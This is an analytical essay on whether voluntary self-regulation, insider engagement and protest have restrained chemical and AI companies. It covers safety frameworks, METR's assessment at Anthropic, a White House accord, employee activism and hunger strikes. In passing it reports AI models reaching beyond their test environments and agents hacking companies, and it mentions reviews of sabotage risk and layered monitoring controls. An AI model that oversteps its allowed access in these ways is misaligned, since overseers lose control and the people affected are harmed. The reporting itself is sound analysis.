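The first problem with Responsible Care is what economists call adverse selection, where a scheme attracts the least desirable members. Membership worked like insurance, because after an accident a company could point to the code to show that it had not been careless. Suppose joining costs $500,000 a year and cuts a company's expected losses from lawsuits and bad publicity by a fifth. A dirty company that expects to lose $10 million saves $2 million, so it joins. A clean company that expects to lose $1 million would save only $200,000, so it stays out. If outsiders can't tell the two apart, the dirty company also gains a better reputation.

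The second problem is that companies that have joined can adopt the code on paper and avoid the expensive parts if nobody checks. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that companies have an incentive to let others pay, because the whole industry shares the damage to its reputation when one of them fails.

The nuclear industry's INPO avoided much of this, because every operator belonged and a regulator backed its inspectors. King and Lenox concluded that a scheme like Responsible Care probably needs outsiders who know enough to judge each company and have the power to punish it.

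### Did outside inspectors help?

The chemical industry partly took this advice. It replaced its old codes in 2002 with a new management system, and from 2005 it required members to be certified by an outside auditor. Andrew King believes the research helped bring about the reform. He writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective schemes combine outside checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of a law.

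Two later studies looked for an effect of certification by testing whether members improved more than non-members after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants over the same period and finds no significant effect on accidents.

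Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have escaped notice. The emissions result more likely occurred because auditors were checking the wrong thing. They certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, but a company can have an excellent system with unambitious targets. Certification also gave nobody the power to shut a plant down, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had.

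### Promises and results

Researchers judged boycotts and voluntary schemes by different standards, so the success rate of about a third for pressure cannot be compared directly with the poor results for voluntary schemes. King's boycott study recorded whether a company conceded, while the Responsible Care studies measured pollution from the plants. Judged by adoption alone, Responsible Care would have been a complete success, because every member of the association had to adopt it. If researchers had measured harm after each of the 53 concessions to boycotters, some of those concessions would probably not have counted as successes. Soule's summary separates concrete concessions from symbolic ones for this reason.

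The cage-free campaigns come closest to a fair test of pressure, because someone later checked whether companies had kept their promises. The campaigns did well, but they made a demand that companies could afford and that outsiders could check by asking what eggs a company bought. A promise to run a chemical plant more safely is much harder to verify.

Few researchers have compared confrontational and cooperative groups on the same outcome. The 2025 study of settlements between American electric utilities and environmental groups is one of the closest attempts, but it too measures agreements rather than reductions in pollution. Even the cooperative groups in that study negotiated with a regulator involved.

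## What has working inside and alongside AI companies achieved?

Many people who fear advanced AI have taken jobs at the companies building it, and some have founded one. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Others work alongside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, which tests their models.

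Insiders hope that staff who understand the dangers can persuade their company to test, delay or reject a technology before the company has made up its mind. They also hope that a cautious company can influence its rivals if it is successful enough that they want to copy it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the hope of a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for researchers who care about responsible behaviour. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

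Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose a cautious leader's example cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 8%, but its speed leaves everyone less time to prepare and adds three percentage points. The chance is then 11%, so the world would have been safer without the company. Nobody can measure either effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions, which is a bad trade if even the best precautions are inadequate.

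OpenAI's record shows how quickly safety staff can lose influence. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024. One, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up the team.

### Safety frameworks and their revisions

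The best evidence that companies copy each other is the spread of safety frameworks, published policies that specify which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, drawing on ideas from ARC Evals, the group that became METR. The framework sorted models into safety levels based on the containment levels that biologists use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

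OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and at least a dozen companies had done so by the end of 2025. Anthropic's example probably helped, but governments were also asking for such policies. Britain had requested them from the leading companies before its AI summit in November 2023.

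The frameworks did lead to new safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and filters that block dangerous answers, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with a new agent two months later, and both companies could still sell their products.

Promises that could slow a company down fared worse. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. The following month, about a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees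 who already had access to the systems that handle the model.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay mainly if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised regular risk reports, some with outside review.

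The pledge to pause had lasted about two years and five months. Biologists also loosened their rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, but they did so because evidence suggested the danger was smaller than they had feared. Anthropic loosened its pledge while its own leaders were warning that the danger was growing. The new reports may be more useful than a promise the company would never have kept, but the pledge was not durable, because Anthropic dropped it when keeping it looked expensive.

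No court could have enforced the original pledge. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, although they may still rewrite them.

### What METR saw, and what the public saw

A company's risk report is more credible if someone outside the company has checked it. In October 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, after seeing drafts with and without the confidential parts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey the company cited was weak evidence.

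METR then gained much closer access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed company staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on training, test scores and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

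They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If each model helps build the next one sooner, companies have less time to find and fix problems, and models could improve faster than anyone can make them safe.

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One broad index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, but it was very uncertain, and it would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

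The public could not check most of this. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern for an honest company as well as for one with something to hide. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

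METR's access still revealed something that outsiders could not have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators.

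Anthropic's framework includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, although Anthropic's own forecasts might have led to the same announcement.

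METR's assessment concerned one of the most serious hazards in AI, and the National Cancer Institute never got comparable information from tobacco companies in more than a decade of cooperation. But METR cannot order a company to do anything, and Anthropic could refuse to give it access again. For an earlier report, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models, and approved what non-public evidence it could publish, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

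Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but thought Congress should demand the full report. Congress could subpoena it, which would not depend on the company's goodwill.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, when it learns from large amounts of text and other data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)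 quotes the passage in full.

Insiders hope to bring about decisions like this one. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted other sacrifices described in the same essay, including moving many researchers from improving the models' capabilities to safety work.

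But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The effect could be this small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and other companies can keep training their own models.

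The forecast leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of work prevents another government from stealing the model, the delay may be worth far more than the forecast two or three days. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has achieved this, and Amodei did not commit the company to delaying later models similarly. No government can enforce the delay, and it could end in January, so it can't yet count as lasting restraint.

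The cause of Anthropic's delay is also uncertain. METR had published its findings less than four weeks earlier, a hunger strike over AI was under way, and Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a law on the pace of AI development. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wanted in that law. Safety-minded leadership probably mattered a good deal, since most companies under similar pressure had not announced a delay.

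On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human abilities. If rivals accept common limits, that would be better evidence for Amodei's theory than the length of Anthropic's own delay.

### The White House accord

Six companies made joint promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September 2026. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

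*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their most capable models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved and make sure problems get fixed.

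The signatories also promised to stop their models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed to a timetable at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) sets out the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

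| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish. For the last item, the companies promised only to "aim" for a meeting, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could hire an auditor by December 31, give it little to examine and still meet the first deadline.

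The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Voluntary agreements depend heavily on the threat of a law, as the earlier models of bargaining with polluters show, and Trump was resisting calls for legislation. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

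Amodei sees the accord as a sign of progress. Earlier in the autumn he had promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and he says the accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The accord does extend outside review to companies that had shown less interest in it. But an auditor who checks whether a company's controls are working may see much less than METR did. When the chemical industry began requiring outside auditors to certify its management systems, researchers found no detectable effect on emissions.

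It is too early to judge whether the accord will last, since none of its deadlines has passed. Companies also had their own reasons to sign, because the recent incidents had embarrassed several of them and a voluntary accord was likely to cost less than a strict law.

### Employees against military contracts

Employees have sometimes tried to force a decision instead of advising on it. The most famous case began in March 2018, when Google's staff and the public learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. By April, about 3,000 employees had signed an open letter against it, according to Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

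Employees had unusual power because few people had their skills. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) attributes the success of such activism partly to high demand for AI experts and partly to their shared culture. Giving up Maven also cost Google little. Google reportedly stood to earn about $9 million from the contract, and its parent company took in more than $130 billion that year, although Google executives hoped for larger contracts later. If Google saw even a small chance of losing a few dozen leading researchers, dropping the contract made financial sense.

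That October Google also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed Google's role more than it changed the use of AI in drone warfare. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. In explaining the change, two senior executives said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, longer than Anthropic's promise to pause, and Google dropped it once military work had become more attractive.

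Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, argues that wins like Maven have become rarer because companies now retaliate more against protesters, and some sign contracts that bar them from cancelling because of pressure from workers. A dispute over a cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021 illustrates both. Israeli officials said the terms would prevent the companies from cutting off services because of a boycott, and in April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists the conflict as still unresolved in 2024.

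Abdalla also searched American newspapers for reports of protests, leaks, lawsuits and other actions by employees of Google and Microsoft. The search found 153, which peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. The data don't record which actions succeeded, so they don't show that the success rate fell. Newspapers may also have lost interest in such stories. The most common cause was employees' own working conditions, at 28%, while protests over Palestine and war together made up 14%.

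Employees with scarce skills don't always use their leverage in favor of caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which was legally supposed to put humanity ahead of investors, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days.

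### When the government punished a limit

Employees at Google had to push their company to limit military work, whereas Anthropic's leaders sought limits themselves. The company already supplied Claude to the Pentagon, but in early 2026 it asked for assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions beyond those in law, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

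The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. Within hours of the government's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the deal contained similar limits, but critics replied that these mostly restated existing law.

Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert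 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

This episode is the clearest case here of a company keeping a limit after it had become costly. The most likely explanation is its leaders' convictions, although the stand also won it public support and pleased many of its staff. But Anthropic never obtained the binding assurances it wanted, and its refusal does not stop the military from using another company's models. The punishment also weakens the "Race to the Top", because rivals have now seen that they could lose government contracts if they copy this limit.

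## What have protests and public blame achieved against AI companies?

Most people who fear AI do not work for the companies that build it and cannot refuse a contract or inspect a model. Since 2023, some of them have protested outside the companies' offices, while journalists and former employees have exposed practices the companies preferred to keep quiet. These exposés have won at least one clear concession. The protests have grown quickly, but changes that they alone caused are much harder to find.

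### The groups and their demands

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants to halt development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most mental work as well as people) until effective regulation is in place. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles a volunteer who put an astrophysics degree on hold to campaign for the group. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, which led to arrests.

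Another group, Stop the AI Race, asks company leaders to promise publicly to pause if their rivals do too. A newer coalition focuses on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to design its own successors. It mainly demands that governments ban RSI or that companies stop it voluntarily (Raemon 2026, *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*).

Other groups worry more about harm that AI is already doing. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug in Britain in late 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. On its website, it complains of misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and data centres. In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions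 launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to press for a federal law.

Some of these demands would hurt companies far more than others. A company that promises to pause if everyone else does gives up almost nothing until everyone else agrees. Ending all AI training would destroy Anthropic's or OpenAI's whole business, which is far more harm than protesters can threaten. Only a government could give a citizens' assembly legal power.

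### How large are the protests?

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). A few dozen came to another in the summer of 2025. In February 2026 about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices near King's Cross, and Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the day.

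On 21 November PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street, the British prime minister's office. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts the crowd in the hundreds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives about 1,000, which may be the organisers' figure. On 5 December Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led another march along the same route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Mills and Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, both report hundreds of marchers.

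Turnout at AI protests in San Francisco has varied. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race marched between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Republic World (2026) reported dozens of demonstrators, while an organiser, Michaël Trazzi, called it "the biggest AI safety protest in US history", according to Futurism. Both may be right, because earlier protests were so small. Hunter (2026) reported in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* that hundreds marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July.

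Later crowds there were smaller. On 20 October Irreplaceable organised a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). About a hundred stood in the rain outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day it went public, according to AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). The Seabrook nuclear plant opened even though police arrested far more than a hundred protesters there in 1977.

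PauseAI's biggest surge in support followed a warning from inside a company. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's posts drew millions of views, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Stories about AI agents hacking companies were already in the news. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. The group protested at Downing Street the following Tuesday, and IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) links the protest to an Anthropic researcher's warning of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade.

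Coxon's resignation and the hacking stories were trigger events, like the discovery of the ozone hole or the Three Mile Island accident. PauseAI did not cause them, but it had been organising for three years, so frightened people had a group to join.

### The hunger strike outside Anthropic

On 23 November 2026 Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, quotes his central demand as "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Callender listed eight conditions and promised to leave if any one of them was met.

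According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Anthropic could meet two of the conditions itself. It could end all AI research and training and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, or it could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Governments could meet two more by ratifying a treaty to halt AI development or by using executive powers to halt RSI in the United States. The other four included a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours and a serious decline in Callender's health.

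The warning was by far the easiest demand to meet. Anthropic had already told investors in its stock market prospectus that AI could end humanity, so it would only have been telling customers the same thing. But investors expect a prospectus to list alarming risks, and customers would read the same words differently on a product they use every day. Britain's cigarette makers accepted health warnings partly because ministers were asking for them, and no government had asked Anthropic for a warning.

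Callender's leverage was the threat of embarrassing Anthropic. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes the view that a strike of more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic". A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four-day fast, and others sat with Callender around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender was still on strike on 2 December, the tenth day (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*), so none of the eight conditions had yet been met.

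Earlier hunger strikes had no more success. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing advanced AI, and fasted outside Anthropic's offices for 30 days. Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. Both companies continued developing advanced AI.

### Why the timing of Anthropic's delay proves little

Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, the eighth day of Callender's strike. The timing is weak evidence that the strike caused the delay, because there were so many protests that autumn that almost any announcement would have followed one closely. Protesters gathered at Downing Street on 15 September, at OpenAI on 20 October and at Anthropic on 19 November. The two-week periods starting on those dates cover 40 of the 91 days from 1 September to 30 November. An announcement on a randomly chosen day would therefore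 have had a 44% chance of falling within two weeks after one of these three protests alone.

Earlier events also make it less likely that the strike caused the delay. In July, AI researchers published a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI development (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay announcing the delay was a sequel to Amodei's September essay. Anthropic was therefore publicly committed to some kind of slowdown two months before Callender stopped eating.

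Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay doesn't rule out protest as a cause, because he was talking about safety and security incidents, and companies seldom credit their critics. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, describes critics who doubt the stated motive because some developers had accused Anthropic of interfering with competing AI projects. These critics wondered whether its safeguards also protected its commercial interests.

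The protests may still have had a slower effect. Hundreds of people marched to Anthropic's offices in July, before Amodei wrote the first essay, and employees almost certainly noticed. But the same march went to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and neither announced a similar delay, which suggests that Anthropic's leadership mattered more than the marchers. The delay was also far smaller than anything the protesters wanted, and Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay.

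Historians interviewed DuPont managers about why they gave up CFCs. Similar testimony about Anthropic, such as an employee reporting that executives had discussed the protests while deciding on the delay, would be stronger evidence of influence than any coincidence of dates.

### Two cases of exposure

The clearest concession came from OpenAI in May 2024. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. For many, those shares were worth a large part of their savings. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, had refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

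The next day Sam Altman apologised, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the threat. On 22 May Vox published company documents containing such provisions, some signed by Altman. OpenAI then told former employees that they could keep their shares whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. All of this took about a week, and nothing else that happened that week explains the reversal well.

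OpenAI gave up little by dropping the threat, which it said it had never used, and the change did not slow any product. Keeping the threat could have badly hurt recruiting, because the people OpenAI needed to hire have their pick of employers. The complaint was also about the treatment of workers, and King and Soule had found that protests about that issue hurt share prices. Anthropic began removing similar terms from its own agreements the following month.

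The change doesn't make any model safer by itself, but it lets people with inside knowledge of a company warn the public. Outside blame worked here because an insider had been willing to lose money and others had leaked documents.

Google's late safety report is a weaker case. Google had also promised at the Seoul summit to be open about how it tested its models for severe risks. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a safety report. Journalists soon noticed, and Google answered that the release was experimental. It published a six-page summary on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller version on 28 April.

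PauseAI's campaign came too late to have prompted the report, though journalists' questions in April may have hurried its release. The report was already two months old on 30 June 2025, when a few dozen protesters held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London offices. In late August, PauseAI published an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, that accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it had kept its commitments.

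Google did publish a safety summary for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, on launch day in November 2025. PauseAI may deserve some credit, but California had by then passed a law requiring such reports at launch from January 2026, so Google would soon have had to publish them anyway.

### Who won the state laws?

California's first attempt at a binding rule was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and let the state sue them if they didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for it to be weakened, won several changes and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies and some Hollywood actors urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

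Newsom then asked a group of academics how the state should regulate AI. Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed it a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) |
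|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Leading companies | Mostly opposed | Anthropic in favour | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour of the final version |
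| Largest fine | A share of the cost of training the model | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Expert advocates did most of the campaigning for these laws. Encode, which began as a youth campaign for AI regulation, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, were among the groups that sponsored bills and lobbied legislators. Well-known researchers supported the bills in public. PauseAI also backed SB 1047. But street protests against AI in 2024 and 2025 seldom drew more than a few dozen people, so fear of the protesters is unlikely to have influenced either governor.

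Companies' support also mattered. The bill that most of them opposed failed, and the two that passed mainly required what the leading companies were already doing. California made the companies' own safety frameworks compulsory, much as Cambridge's city council had done with the biologists' guidelines. The content of these rules therefore came from insider engagement.

Since companies can still rewrite their frameworks, the laws restrain them only as much as they choose. The fines are also small relative to revenue. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, or about $1 million every 40 minutes. Still, a company that hides a serious incident is now breaking the law and not just a promise, which gives officials grounds to act that they lacked before.

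They may not last, either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network of political funds in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The same article credits insiders with parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI and of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has moved to delay parts of the Act.

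In Britain, where the marches have grown most steadily, neither shaming campaigns nor insider engagement has yet produced a law on advanced AI. Anadolu Ajansı reports that a parliamentary human rights committee has called for such a law and an independent regulator.

### Did protest change public opinion?

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties agreed that it was too fast, which is unusual for a political question in the United States.

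Americans already felt this way when protests consisted of a handful of people. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and stayed at about half for the next two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and PauseAI was founded the following spring. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. The wording differed from AP-NORC's, so we can't tell from the two polls whether worry has since grown or shrunk.

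British opinion moved in the same direction before the big marches. The share of respondents who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2023 survey to 72% in its next survey, published in early 2025.

The influence probably ran mostly from public worry to protest. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI's American branch, told Transformer that the group's job was to "tap into that popularity and channel it into action". Protest could still matter by reminding politicians that voters care. The marches of autumn 2026 may also have changed some minds, but AP-NORC's poll came out before the largest of them.

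### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man linked to Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member in a dispute over money and renounced non-violence. It said it had warned the police and the AI companies because it feared he might get a weapon. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted in its public online chat but had no role in the organisation.

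Neither incident led OpenAI to change a safety rule. Whether or not such acts reduce support for the moderate groups, they have already forced those groups to spend time explaining who does and doesn't belong to them. This gets harder as the groups grow, because a campaign that gains tens of thousands of supporters in a few days, as PauseAI did in Britain in September, can't get to know them all.

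## Does treating insiders as enemies help or hurt?

People who fear AI mostly agree that threats and petrol bombs are wrong. They disagree much more about how to treat the researchers, engineers and safety staff at AI companies. Some want to shame them into leaving. Others want to keep them as allies, because a worried employee can persuade a manager, leak a document or warn the public.

Earlier campaigns offer little guidance on treating insiders as enemies, because most of them blamed companies. The "truth" advertisements attacked cigarette makers, not their laboratory staff, and European campaigners against GM crops made Monsanto the villain. Critics of nuclear power welcomed engineers who resigned from General Electric and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gained a good deal from them.

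### The case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, made the case for stigma in 2023. He argued that people avoid work that others consider evil, even if it is legal and pays well. If the public came to see building human-level AI that way, friends, relatives and potential partners would shun the researchers, and many would move to fields such as cybersecurity or computer games, which pay well and carry no shame. Miller thought AI researchers would be especially sensitive because they were used to admiration, whereas scientists who study controversial subjects, such as sex differences, have had decades to get used to hostility.

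He expected the stigma to spread from people to companies. Investors who avoid tobacco or weapons would also avoid AI, and a large technology company might close its AI division to protect its share price. Banks, law firms and landlords would worry about their own reputations and turn AI companies away.

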